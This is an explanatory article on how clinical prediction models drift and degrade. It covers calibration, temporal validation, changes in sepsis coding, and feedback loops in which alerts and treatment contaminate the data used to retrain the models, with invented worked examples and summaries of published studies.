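| All 10,000 | 10% | 15% | 1,500 |

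The model predicts 1,000 cases but 1,500 occur, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.5. Its AUROC is 0.76, and a corrected model that predicted 6%, 18% and 60% would have the same AUROC. But at an alert threshold of 15%, the outdated model flags 1,000 patients and catches 600 of the 1,500 cases, while the corrected model flags 4,000 and catches 1,140.

The observed-to-expected ratio would catch this error, but it can miss others, because predictions that are too high in one group can cancel out predictions that are too low in another. Davis and colleagues call the ratio a crude measure that may hide drift in the risk ranges that matter most.

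Recent studies have found that calibration worsened while AUROC held up. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) describes a model of severe tooth loss that researchers fitted to a 2016 US health survey and applied unchanged to later rounds. By 2024, its AUROC had dropped only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but its observed-to-expected ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning it predicted about 27% more cases than the survey recorded. These are survey data, so they don't show how quickly a hospital model would drift.

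*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) describes a smaller test on 152 later patients. AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. Neither the outcome rate nor any of the model's six inputs differed significantly from the development data, so a check on those alone would probably not have detected the problem.

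### Testing on later patients

When developers pick the test patients at random, patients from every year end up in both the training set and the test set, so the test can't show how well the model will perform after a later change. To measure that, developers have to train on earlier years and test on later ones.

Cross-validation and testing on later patients can give very different results. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* (2025) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.924 in five-fold cross-validation on data from 2020 to 2023, but only 0.586 on patients from 2024. The share of infections resistant to all the drugs tested had halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%, which the paper describes as pronounced label shift. But label shift on its own leaves AUROC unchanged, so something else must have contributed. The mix of bacterial species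 had also changed, and cross-validation may have overestimated the model's performance. The 2024 figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 patients (95% interval 0.47 to 0.70).

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) shows what a random split can hide. It draws on MIMIC-III, a widely used research database of intensive-care records from a single US hospital. The public version conceals treatment dates, but the researchers obtained the year of each of 21,877 stays. They used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care.

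In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and every measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor and colleagues imitated annual retraining by testing models on each year from 2003 onward, after training them on all earlier years. The AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29 from its 2003 level. When they split the data at random instead of by year, the same type of model had an AUROC of 0.82, which gave no sign of the problem.

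Most of the models did not recover quickly, even though the researchers retrained them every year. One type of neural network began to improve after about two years of data from the new system. Recovery was probably slow because the first refits had almost no examples of the new identifiers, and the old identifiers the models had learned to use were now empty.

Changing the inputs helped. Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to group the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate identifiers fed the same column. This reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.29 to 0.06. The grouping took manual work and fits only that database, so another hospital would have to make its own.

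### Faults that need a data repair

In 2008 only the database entries had changed, not the patients' hearts. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that technical faults like this can make a model seem to have degraded when it is still accurate. The remedy is to reconnect the model's inputs, ideally before the new system goes live.

A team at the Mayo Clinic found a smaller fault of this kind in a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an apparent gradual decline in tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, which the training data did not contain, so the change looked like covariate shift even though doctors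 were not ordering fewer tests. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the existing troponin feature. If they had refitted the model without noticing the problem, it would probably have learned to rely less on a useful test. Software that compares new inputs with the training data can flag such a change, but somebody still has to find the cause.

Live data can also differ from the data used in development even when patients and their care haven't changed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan will become infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They had trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using a research database that receives records up to a week late. From July 2020, they ran it for a year on a live feed without showing the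 scores to clinicians. Afterwards, they extracted the same year's records again from the research database.

| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The first two columns use the same data source in different years, and the last two use different sources for the same patients. AUROC did not fall between the two years, but it fell by 0.016 with the switch to live data. The Brier score worsened by 0.026 in total, and 0.023 of that came from the change of year.

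The differences in AUROC were small enough to be due to chance. Only 0.7% of the patients developed the infection, so predicting a 0.7% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's risk scores were far too high to be used as probabilities in either year, partly because the study used each patient's highest daily score.

Medication history was one of the weak points of the live feed. When the researchers replaced it with the research database's version, AUROC in the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Refitting the model on the research database would not have solved this, because the live model never receives the more complete records in time.

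### Models that hold up

Not every model declines, and some of those that do need only a small correction. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) examined a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between eras. Yet a model tested on later patients still ranked them by risk about as well, and its calibration slope stayed close to 1. The paper's explanation is that the changes in the individual factors partly offset each other. The model did predict too many deaths overall, but a team can fix that by re-estimating the baseline risk (the b₀ in a logistic regression) and leaving the other weights unchanged.

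Nestor and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models of kidney injury in hospital largely kept their performance over nine years, although their calibration got worse. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues found no significant trend in the calibration of the LACE+ readmission model over its first two and a half years. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, concludes that calibration commonly deteriorates within one to three years, but also mentions a model whose calibration slope stayed stable for about three years. Few of the studies it covers followed a model for more than 12 months, so nobody knows how typical either result is.

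Retraining can help when patients or practice really have changed. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several schedules on real records that spanned major disruptions. With weekly retraining, the Brier score was 0.113 and the calibration intercept, ideally zero, was 0.034. Without retraining, they were 0.123 and 0.321. An intercept of 0.321 means the odds of admission were roughly 38% higher than predicted.

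At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a model that searches radiology reports for follow-up recommendations had become less accurate. Murphy reports in *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* that a new model trained with more recent data found 80% of the recommendations, compared with 66% for the original. The hospital's researchers also tried new algorithms, so the recent data may not account for all of the improvement.

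Retraining suits the emergency department because the outcome keeps its meaning: a child is either admitted or not. Sepsis codes are much less stable.

### Changes in codes and definitions

In US billing data, sepsis appeared to become far more common between 2009 and 2014. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues checked this against clinical data in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (2017). They defined sepsis by a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital) and signs of organ failure, such as the start of mechanical ventilation. They had records from 409 hospitals and analysed trends using 7.8 million hospitalisations at those with data from earlier years.

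| | Change per year, sepsis codes | Change per year, clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Deaths in hospital among those cases | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths or discharges to hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

The first row adds up to a rise of about 63% in coded sepsis and 3% in clinically defined sepsis over five years. Some of the difference comes from more complete coding. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. That is a relative increase of about 22%, which is too small to account for the rise in codes. Many of the additional codes therefore probably went to patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think hospitals had become better at recognising sepsis, including milder cases.

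The clinical criteria aren't a perfect standard either. Doctors reviewed 510 charts and found that the criteria identified 69.7% of the true cases, while explicit codes identified 32.3%. The criteria also depend on which tests doctors order. Rhee and colleagues had decided in advance to leave lactate results out of the trend analysis because hospitals were testing lactate increasingly often. With lactate included, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

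Even death in hospital is a less reliable outcome than it seems, because hospitals were discharging more sepsis patients to hospices, where their deaths no longer counted as deaths in hospital. Over these years, a model that predicts deaths among patients with sepsis codes would have seemed to increasingly overestimate the risk of death, and recalibrating it would have lowered its predictions. Part of that reduction would have reflected milder cases and hospice discharges rather than better survival.

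Payment is one reason for changes in coding. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that clinicians diagnosed and coded sepsis more diligently because they were more aware of it and there were financial rewards for coding more severe illness.

Coding can drift downwards as well as upwards. According to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis there rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when measured from clinical data, but fell by 4.0% a year when measured from explicit codes. A correction based on US trends would have made the Hong Kong figures less accurate.

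Official definitions also change. The Sepsis-3 definition dates only from 2016, and *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* notes that estimates of how common and how deadly sepsis is depend on the definition used. Models that read tissue samples have the same problem. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out that the criteria for grading and staging tumours keep evolving, so the correct label for an unchanged slide can change from one year to the next.

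### How retraining absorbs a coding change

Suppose the invented hospital's codes are perfect at first, with 1,000 true sepsis cases and 1,000 coded ones. Then an insurer starts paying more for sepsis than for a simple infection, and coders give the sepsis code to 300 patients who have only a simple infection. True cases stay at 1,000, but coded cases rise to 1,300. For simplicity, the model sorts patients into three groups.

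| Group | Patients | True cases | Coded cases, before and after | Predicted risk, before and after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe signs | 1,000 | 660 | 660 → 660 | 66% → 66% |
| Infection with mild signs | 2,000 | 200 | 200 → 500 | 10% → 25% |
| Everyone else | 7,000 | 140 | 140 → 140 | 2% → 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,300 | 10% → 13% |

The old model now appears out of date because it predicts 1,000 cases while 1,300 are coded, a ratio of coded to predicted cases of 1.3. The team refits it on the new records, and the ratio returns to 1. But the ratio of true sepsis cases to predicted cases falls from 1 to 0.77, so the update has made a perfectly calibrated model overpredict sepsis.

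AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. Measured against the new codes, it is 0.877 for both versions of the model, slightly higher than the old model's 0.873 before the coding change. Splitting the data by time wouldn't reveal it either if the training and test years both came after the change.

Nurses would notice the extra false alarms, though. With an alert threshold of 20%, the old model flags only the 1,000 patients with severe signs, while the refitted model also flags the 2,000 with mild signs. False alarms rise from 340 to 2,140, and precision falls from 66% to 29%. The additional alerts identify 200 more patients with sepsis, but the hospital could have identified them with the old model by lowering its threshold to 10%. It had decided that a 10% risk did not justify an alert, and the refit reversed the effect of that decision without anyone discussing it.

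The same rise in codes could also mean that coders had started to record 300 septic patients they would previously have missed. In that case, retraining would have brought the model closer to the truth. The team couldn't distinguish the two cases from the counts alone. They would have to review the charts of some newly coded patients, or check whether clinically defined sepsis had risen too.

AI documentation tools, which draft clinical notes and may suggest codes, could make coding more or less accurate. If a tool reminded doctors to record sepsis they had recognised but left out of their notes, the labels would improve. If it suggested sepsis for every infected patient with a fever, the result could look like the table above. The US figures end in 2014 and the Hong Kong figures in 2018, before tools based on large language models came into use, so they don't measure those tools' effect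 on coding.

A hospital could measure this effect by recording when each ward starts using the tool and comparing coded sepsis with clinically defined sepsis before and after. The rollout period needs particular care because a model refitted while only some wards have the tool could learn to give patients on those wards higher scores, as happened with the two groups of wards whose notes differed in quality.

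## When successful treatment hides risk from the next model

A model can also change its own training data by working well. When an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the record shows a patient with worrying readings who stayed well. Every entry is accurate, but a model trained on enough of these records will learn to classify patients with those readings as low risk. Once the hospital installs that model, these patients stop triggering alerts, even though they are in as much danger without treatment as before.

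The first model's prediction was self-negating because it prompted the action that stopped it from coming true. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) gave an early account of this problem in health care, arguing that the more a model and its treatments improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. If a model predicts 400 deaths among 1,000 patients and doctors prevent 300 of them, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.25, which looks like poor calibration. Yet the model may be right about what would have happened without treatment. Lenert and colleagues warned that refitting may not be the best response. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that even a validated model can lose accuracy this way, because its predictions are based on a time when nobody was acting on them.

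In a reply published the same year, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues write that doctors need to know the patient's risk if nobody intervenes, which they call the treatment-naive risk. A model fitted to ordinary records instead estimates a mixture of the patient's own risk and the effects of whatever treatment similar patients received. It can therefore class high-risk patients as low-risk, and the problem gets worse when a team updates a successful model.

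Even the first version of a model has this problem, because doctors were treating patients before it existed. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that people who use a score to decide whom to treat implicitly assume that it estimates the risk without treatment. Many wards also already had simpler warning systems. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give paradoxical results if they ignore the effects of those systems. Retraining adds a feedback loop, because each model affects the data used to train the next. Contamination bias is the resulting error in the retrained model.

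### What the second model estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a team repeatedly retrains a model after doctors have acted on its scores. One of their examples is a score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Suppose a drug raises the risk and the score picks this up. In January, doctors see the scores and take some patients off the drug. In December, the team fits a new model to the features recorded in January, before those patients stopped taking the drug, and to the admissions that followed. The new model underestimates how much the drug raises the risk.

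As before, X stands for a patient's features and Y for the outcome. The first score, ρ(0), estimates E[Y | X], which for a yes-or-no outcome is just the probability of the event given the features. The second score, ρ(1), estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ(0))]

where do(ρ(0)) means that the hospital calculated the first score and showed it to people who could act on it. If every patient gets a score, nobody can observe E[Y | X] any longer.

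To follow the process further, Liley and colleagues assume that the patients, the disease and the doctors' response to any given score stay the same. Each refit uses only the latest period's records, with features from before treatment, and there is enough data to make the estimate exact. For patients with a given set of features, let h(ρ) be the risk that remains after doctors have responded to a score of ρ. The scores then follow the rule

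ρ(e+1) = h(ρ(e))

Higher scores prompt more treatment, so h decreases as ρ increases. If h is also smooth, exactly one score z satisfies h(z) = z. This score, the fixed point, correctly predicts the risk after everyone has reacted to it.

Whether the scores reach the fixed point z depends on how strongly doctors react to small differences in score. If a score near z is too high by a small amount d, the next score is off by about h′(z) · d, where h′(z) is the slope of h at z. The slope is negative, so a score that is too high leads to one that is too low. If the slope is between −1 and 0, the errors shrink and the scores converge. If it is below −1, the errors grow and the scores end up alternating between two values. Nothing more complicated can happen, because applying h twice gives an increasing function, so every second score keeps moving in the same direction until it settles.

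### Scores that converge

Take 1,000 patients with an untreated risk of 0.40, and suppose that doctors give more care the higher the score. The care removes a share of the risk equal to 1.5 times the score, so

h(ρ) = 0.40 × (1 − 1.5ρ)

A score of 40% prompts enough care to remove 60% of the risk, while a score of 16% prompts enough to remove only 24%.

| Model in use | Predicted risk | Events among 1,000 patients |
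|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 |
| First | 40% | 160 |
| Second | 16% | 304 |
| Third | 30.4% | 218 |
| Fourth | 21.8% | 269 |
| Long run | 25% | 250 |

The team fits the second model to data from the period when the first was in use. Among held-out patients from that period, 16% had the event and the model predicts 16%, so it is perfectly calibrated on its validation data. The same is true of every later version. But once the second model is in use, doctors become less cautious, and 304 events occur where it predicted 160. The team will probably attribute this to drift and refit the model again.

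The slope of h is −0.6, so each score is 60% as far from the fixed point as the one before. After enough refits, the score stays at 25%, and 25% of patients have the event. Validation and live monitoring results now match, so the model looks finished, but there are 250 events in each period instead of the 160 there would have been if the hospital had kept the first model.

The hospital also gives these patients less care than it did under the first model, and might use the time it saves to help others. Liley and colleagues therefore compare scores that lead to the same total amount of care. In their example, half the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and half have 73%. At the fixed point, the risks after treatment are 23% and 63%, which average 42.8%. Giving all of that care to the high-risk half results in risks of 27% and 58%, which average 42.3%. The difference is only about five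 events per 1,000 patients, but it shows that a stable score isn't necessarily the best one for patients.

### Scores that alternate

When care changes in proportion to the score, the scores converge unless the response is very strong. In the first example, they would stop converging only if the multiplier rose from 1.5 to 2.5, at which point the first model's alerts would eliminate the risk completely. Most alerts depend on a threshold instead, so a tiny change in the score can make a large difference to care.

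Suppose that doctors treat the same 1,000 patients only if the score is above 0.30, and that treatment cuts the risk from 0.40 to 0.10. The first model gives them a score of 0.40, so they all get treatment and 100 have the event. The second model learns a risk of 0.10 from those outcomes and triggers no alerts, so 400 have the event. The third learns 0.40 and the alerts come back. The scores keep alternating for as long as the team keeps refitting the model. Again, each version is perfectly calibrated on its own validation data. The average is 250 events per period, compared with 100 if the hospital had never updated the model.

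The theorem of Liley and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes a smooth response and this one has a jump and no fixed point. But the scores can also alternate without a jump. If doctors' thresholds are spread evenly between 20% and 40%, the slope around the fixed point is −1.5 and the scores end up alternating between 0.40 and 0.10. If the thresholds are spread between 10% and 50%, the slope is −0.75 and the scores converge to about 0.27.

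Training on all the records so far, instead of just the latest period, leads to an average of 300 events per period in this example, which is worse than alternation. Liley and colleagues list the consequences of training this way as an open problem, but here they are easy to calculate. The second model would average the periods before and after the first model's release and predict 0.25, so it would trigger no alerts. From then on, the score would stay around 0.30, and patients would get alerts in only one period out of three. Older records could help a team notice that its scores are swinging, but Liley and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether an old model is wrong because the world has changed or because doctors acted on it.

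The second example generalises to other risks and treatments. Let r be the untreated risk, t the alert threshold and q the share of events that alerts prevent. The next model learns a risk of r(1 − q), so it drops the alerts for all patients whose untreated risk is above t but no higher than t / (1 − q). With a threshold of 30%:

| Share of events that alerts prevent | Patients who lose their alerts at the next refit |
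|---|---|
| 10% | Those with an untreated risk of 30% to 33% |
| 50% | Those with an untreated risk of 30% to 60% |
| 75% | Everyone who had an alert |

The more effective the alerts are, the more patients stop getting them after the model is retrained. This simple account assumes that doctors depend entirely on the alerts. In practice, they would still recognise and treat many of these patients, and people who had worked with the first model might keep watching for the signs it had flagged.

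Contamination can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital has another 2,000 patients with an untreated risk of 15%, who never had alerts. The second model predicts a 15% risk for them and 10% for the patients in the most danger, so lowering the threshold enough to restore the lost alerts would also flag the lower-risk group. The first model could cover the high-risk group by flagging 1,000 patients, including 600 who would have been fine without treatment, while the second has to flag all 3,000, including 2,300 who would have been fine.

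A team may also draw the wrong conclusion about its methods. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that could predict only two risk values, followed by a logistic regression that could match the true risk exactly. When they trained both on records unaffected by any model, the crude model was off by 12.4 percentage points on average and the regression by 5.6. When they trained the regression on records from the period when doctors were acting on the crude model, it was off from the untreated risk by 21.5 points. A team comparing that error with the crude model's would probably have blamed the regression.

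### Simulations on intensive-care records

The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 study of this problem by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The patients and their features were real, but the use of the models was simulated. The researchers varied how often doctors followed a prediction and how often the resulting treatment worked, then altered the outcomes accordingly.

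They looked at three situations, with the results that I.M. Matters reports. For the first two, the researchers held sensitivity at 90%.

| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The retrained model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then develops a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
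| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28% |

Suppose a model at the invented hospital has a specificity of 80%, so it raises 1,800 false alarms among the 9,000 patients without sepsis. Losing 9% of that specificity would raise the number to about 2,450, and losing 39% would raise it to about 4,600. (If the losses are in percentage points, the increases are somewhat larger.) The cause is presumably the same as in the example with 3,000 patients. The retrained model ranks some high-risk patients too low, so keeping sensitivity at 90% means lowering the threshold until it includes them, along with many healthier people.

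The second situation involves no retraining. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so failing kidneys look less deadly in the records than they are without treatment. A hospital could have this problem because of a model that another department bought years earlier. The third situation can occur without new training data. If doctors act on one model's warning, the other model's prediction for the same patient becomes out of date, even if both models are locked.

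The width of the ranges matters as much as the figures, because the losses depend on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation shows that one retraining can do serious damage under the conditions it modeled. Predicting the damage at a particular hospital requires measuring how many events its alerts prevent.

### Measuring the effect of alerts in Toronto

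A team at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto tried to do this for CHARTwatch, a model that has been predicting deterioration on the hospital's medical wards since October 2020. It runs hourly on demographics, laboratory results and vital signs, and sends high-risk alerts to the phones of the ward's doctors and charge nurses, according to *From compute to care*. The hospital wanted to know whether retraining the model was safe.

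In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. They wanted to estimate the effective intervention rate, the chance that an alert saves a patient who would otherwise have had the bad outcome. Clinicians answered "expected" for 36 alerts, "agree" for 30 and "disagree" for 34. Those who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it.

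The researchers then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and varied the model's sensitivity, the type of model and how often it was retrained. The setting closest to CHARTwatch's observed performance had a rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%. In that setting, out of every 100 patients who would have deteriorated without the model, it would flag 70 and the alerts would prevent deterioration in 7, so 93 would still deteriorate. In the example with alternating scores, only 25 out of 100 would.

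Each retraining of CHARTwatch changed its AUROC by less than 2%, which Colacci and colleagues call limited, but they also found that the effect accumulates. If each retraining lowered the AUROC by 0.01, for instance, a model that started at 0.80 would be at 0.75 after five. A hospital could tolerate that decline for a long time if it refits every few years, but not if it refits every month.

This is more reassuring than the results from intensive care. The low intervention rate probably explains much of the difference, and the choice of measure may explain some of it. Specificity at 90% sensitivity depends heavily on the cases the model ranks lowest, while AUROC averages over the whole ranking and can barely change when scores fall across the board. A change of less than 2% in AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a larger loss at the threshold the hospital uses.

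The rate is uncertain. If alerts had prevented 10 events in 100 opportunities, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, and the review had fewer opportunities than that because not every flagged patient would have deteriorated. Reviewers also have to judge what would have happened without the alert, which isn't recorded in any chart. The study covers one model at one hospital. The team presented it as a poster in 2025, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Still, it is the only one of these studies that measured how clinicians responded to a live model, and even in this study the retraining was simulated. None of the studies observed a retrained model withholding alerts from real patients because an earlier version had helped similar patients.

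### Dropping patients from the training data

Some models don't need a remedy. Liley and colleagues consider ordinary refitting appropriate if nobody acts on the score, as when surgeons use EuroSCORE's successor only to tell patients what to expect. It may also be appropriate for predicting what will happen under current care, which could be enough for planning beds. If a model guides treatment, the team has to account for the treatment's effect on outcomes.

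The simplest option is to remove them. Colacci and colleagues tried dropping every patient who had an alert but no event, since the alert might have been the reason there was no event. They concluded that this may help to reduce contamination bias. The trouble is that most of these patients would have been fine anyway. Take 1,000 flagged patients with an untreated risk of 40%:

| | Alerts prevent 10% of events | Alerts prevent 75% of events |
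|---|---|---|
| Events that still occur | 360 | 100 |
| Patients saved by the alert | 40 | 300 |
| Patients who would have been fine anyway | 600 | 600 |
| Risk learned from all the records | 36% | 10% |
| Risk learned after dropping flagged patients without events | 100% | 100% |

Everyone left in the flagged group had the event, so the model learns that the event is certain. A real model would still overestimate the risk, but by less, because it would also learn from similar patients who had no alert and perhaps from records that predate the first model. At a rate like CHARTwatch's, leaving the records alone gives an estimate only 4 points too low, so the remedy makes calibration much worse. AUROC would probably not show this, because the remedy keeps flagged patients near the top of the ranking.

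Dropping flagged patients who had no event may also keep patients in the high-risk group who don't belong there. Suppose the first model wrongly flags a group whose true risk is 5%. Dropping the 95% who had no event removes all the evidence that these were false alarms, so the next model flags the group again, with more confidence. This is similar to the problem of errors that become labels, except that here the team deletes the correct labels.

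Dropping all flagged patients, whether or not they had an event, avoids this bias. The alert depends only on the features, so the remaining records still reflect the correct risk for the patients they cover. But they no longer cover anyone above the threshold, so the model has to extrapolate to the patients for whom its predictions matter most. The team could fill the gap with records from before the first release, but those wouldn't reflect later changes in the disease or its treatment.

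### Modelling the treatment

A team that knows what share of events the alerts prevent can correct the model's risk estimates directly. In the example with alternating scores, the second model learns a risk of 10%. Alerts prevent 75% of events, so dividing by the 25% that still happen recovers the true risk of 40%. This correction is sensitive to mistakes when treatment works well. If the team believed that alerts prevented 60% of events, it would estimate a risk of 25%, and the patients would still get no alert. A similar mistake does far less harm when alerts prevent few events. If they prevented 10% and the team guessed 20%, it would estimate a risk of 45% instead of 40%.

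Simply adding treatment to the model as another input and then asking for the prediction without treatment may not be enough. Lenert and colleagues recommended modelling outcomes and interventions together. Sperrin and colleagues agreed with the aim but argued that modelling interventions directly is not sufficient, because working out what would have happened to the same patients under different care requires explicit causal reasoning.

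Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the database. Doctors can see that 500 of them are sicker, with a 60% risk of an event if untreated, and treat only those. The other 500 have a 20% risk, so the average untreated risk is 40%. Treatment halves the risk, so 30% of the treated patients have the event, compared with 20% of the untreated. A model with treatment as an input will therefore predict a higher risk with treatment than without it, and its estimate of the untreated risk will be 20%, half the true average. Specialist methods can adjust for the reasons doctors treat some patients and not others, but only if those reasons are in the data. And if every flagged patient gets treatment, there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with.

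Liley and colleagues suggest collecting more information about what happens between the score and the outcome. In the example of emergency admissions, the team could record patients' medication again in February, after doctors had responded to the scores, and relate the year's admissions to those later values. The team could also fix the response in advance, for instance with a rule that doctors stop a certain drug whenever the score is above 50%. The team would then know what each score led to, but the rule might bring the procedure under medical device regulation.

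Both approaches assume that a value reached through treatment carries the same risk as one that occurs naturally. Liley and colleagues admit this assumption may be unrealistic. A patient whose blood pressure is normal because of three drugs may not be as safe as one who never needed them. If the assumption fails, the model will underestimate the risk for people whose readings look good because of treatment.

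In a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed, they also describe adding a second model instead of replacing the first. The hospital keeps using the first model and providing the care it prompts. A second score of 10% is then correct, because it means the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the first score. In the example with alternating scores, the patients would keep their alerts. But the hospital would have to maintain a growing number of models and treatments, the cost has no upper limit, and under some assumptions the scores behave chaotically.

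### Recording how clinicians use the model

All these corrections require the hospital to know whose care the model influenced. In the University of Michigan account, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly set up a way to track these patients. A useful log would store the model version, the score, the time of any alert, whether a clinician saw it and what they did next. An ordinary patient record may show that somebody received antibiotics at 3 pm but not that an alert went off at 2:50.

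With the log, a team could measure how much of its training data an earlier model could have affected, and estimate the effective intervention rate from many more than 100 alerts. The log would also help when models interfere with each other. For example, the developers of a new model for predicting death could see which patients had received an alert about their kidneys.

But a log doesn't correct anything by itself, and using it carelessly brings back the same biases. Treating patients whose alerts were ignored as if they had never been scored would make the untreated risk seem too low, because clinicians tend to ignore alerts for patients who look well to them. The log also misses indirect effects. A nurse who has seen many alerts for fast breathing may start to watch for it in patients who never trigger one, and a low score may lead staff to check a patient less often. The log still lacks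 a comparison between similar patients with and without alerts, which a hospital can get reliably only by withholding some alerts at random.

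## When a model's errors become its own labels

Treatment can prevent the event that a model accurately warned about, which makes the warning look wrong afterwards. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that people's response to it makes the predicted outcome, or a record of that outcome, more likely, so even an inaccurate prediction can look right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life support, which can itself cause the death.

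A model's error can become a label because the prediction changes what happens to the patient or what staff write down. Such self-fulfilling errors make the model appear to get better, so they are harder to notice than cases where good treatment hides a risk. In those cases the model appears to get worse, and somebody may investigate.

### Forecasts of death that come true

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical unit that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Under the unit's rule, such patients don't get ECMO, and they die. The records for 2020 to 2025 therefore contain no survivors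 among them, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

Every label in this example is accurate, because the patients did die. But the unit wants to know how many such patients would survive with ECMO, and its new records can't be used to estimate that. If ECMO improved enough to save 20% of them, nobody at the unit would find out.

Doctors' forecasts can have the same effect. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that when doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies whether or not the forecast was right, so they can't learn from a mistake. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such mistakes might occur in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Their registry covered 2,391 patients at one centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because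 of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, some perhaps after doctors had held back treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed all 1,431 deaths and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
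| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

A model trained on these records would treat all 1,431 deaths as unavoidable, which would be nearly right for most of the patients. The error would matter more if the patients with a real chance of survival had something in common, as the transplant patients did in the ECMO example. The estimates are uncertain, because the experts knew the patients had died and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

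Some evidence suggests, however, that careful forecasts can be mostly right. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a centre where doctors usually waited at least seven days before withdrawing life support. Some patients stayed on it despite poor findings. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries among them, although they may have differed from patients whose life support was withdrawn.

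### Alerts that lead to a diagnosis

An alert can also lead to a recorded diagnosis in a patient who doesn't have the disease. Suppose a patient without sepsis triggers an alert. A nurse takes a blood culture, a doctor starts antibiotics as a precaution and writes "possible sepsis", and a coder records the diagnosis as sepsis. The false alarm now counts as a correct prediction. Something similar could happen in imaging if software marks a harmless spot on a scan, the radiologist reports a suspected nodule, and the developers take their next labels from radiologists' reports.

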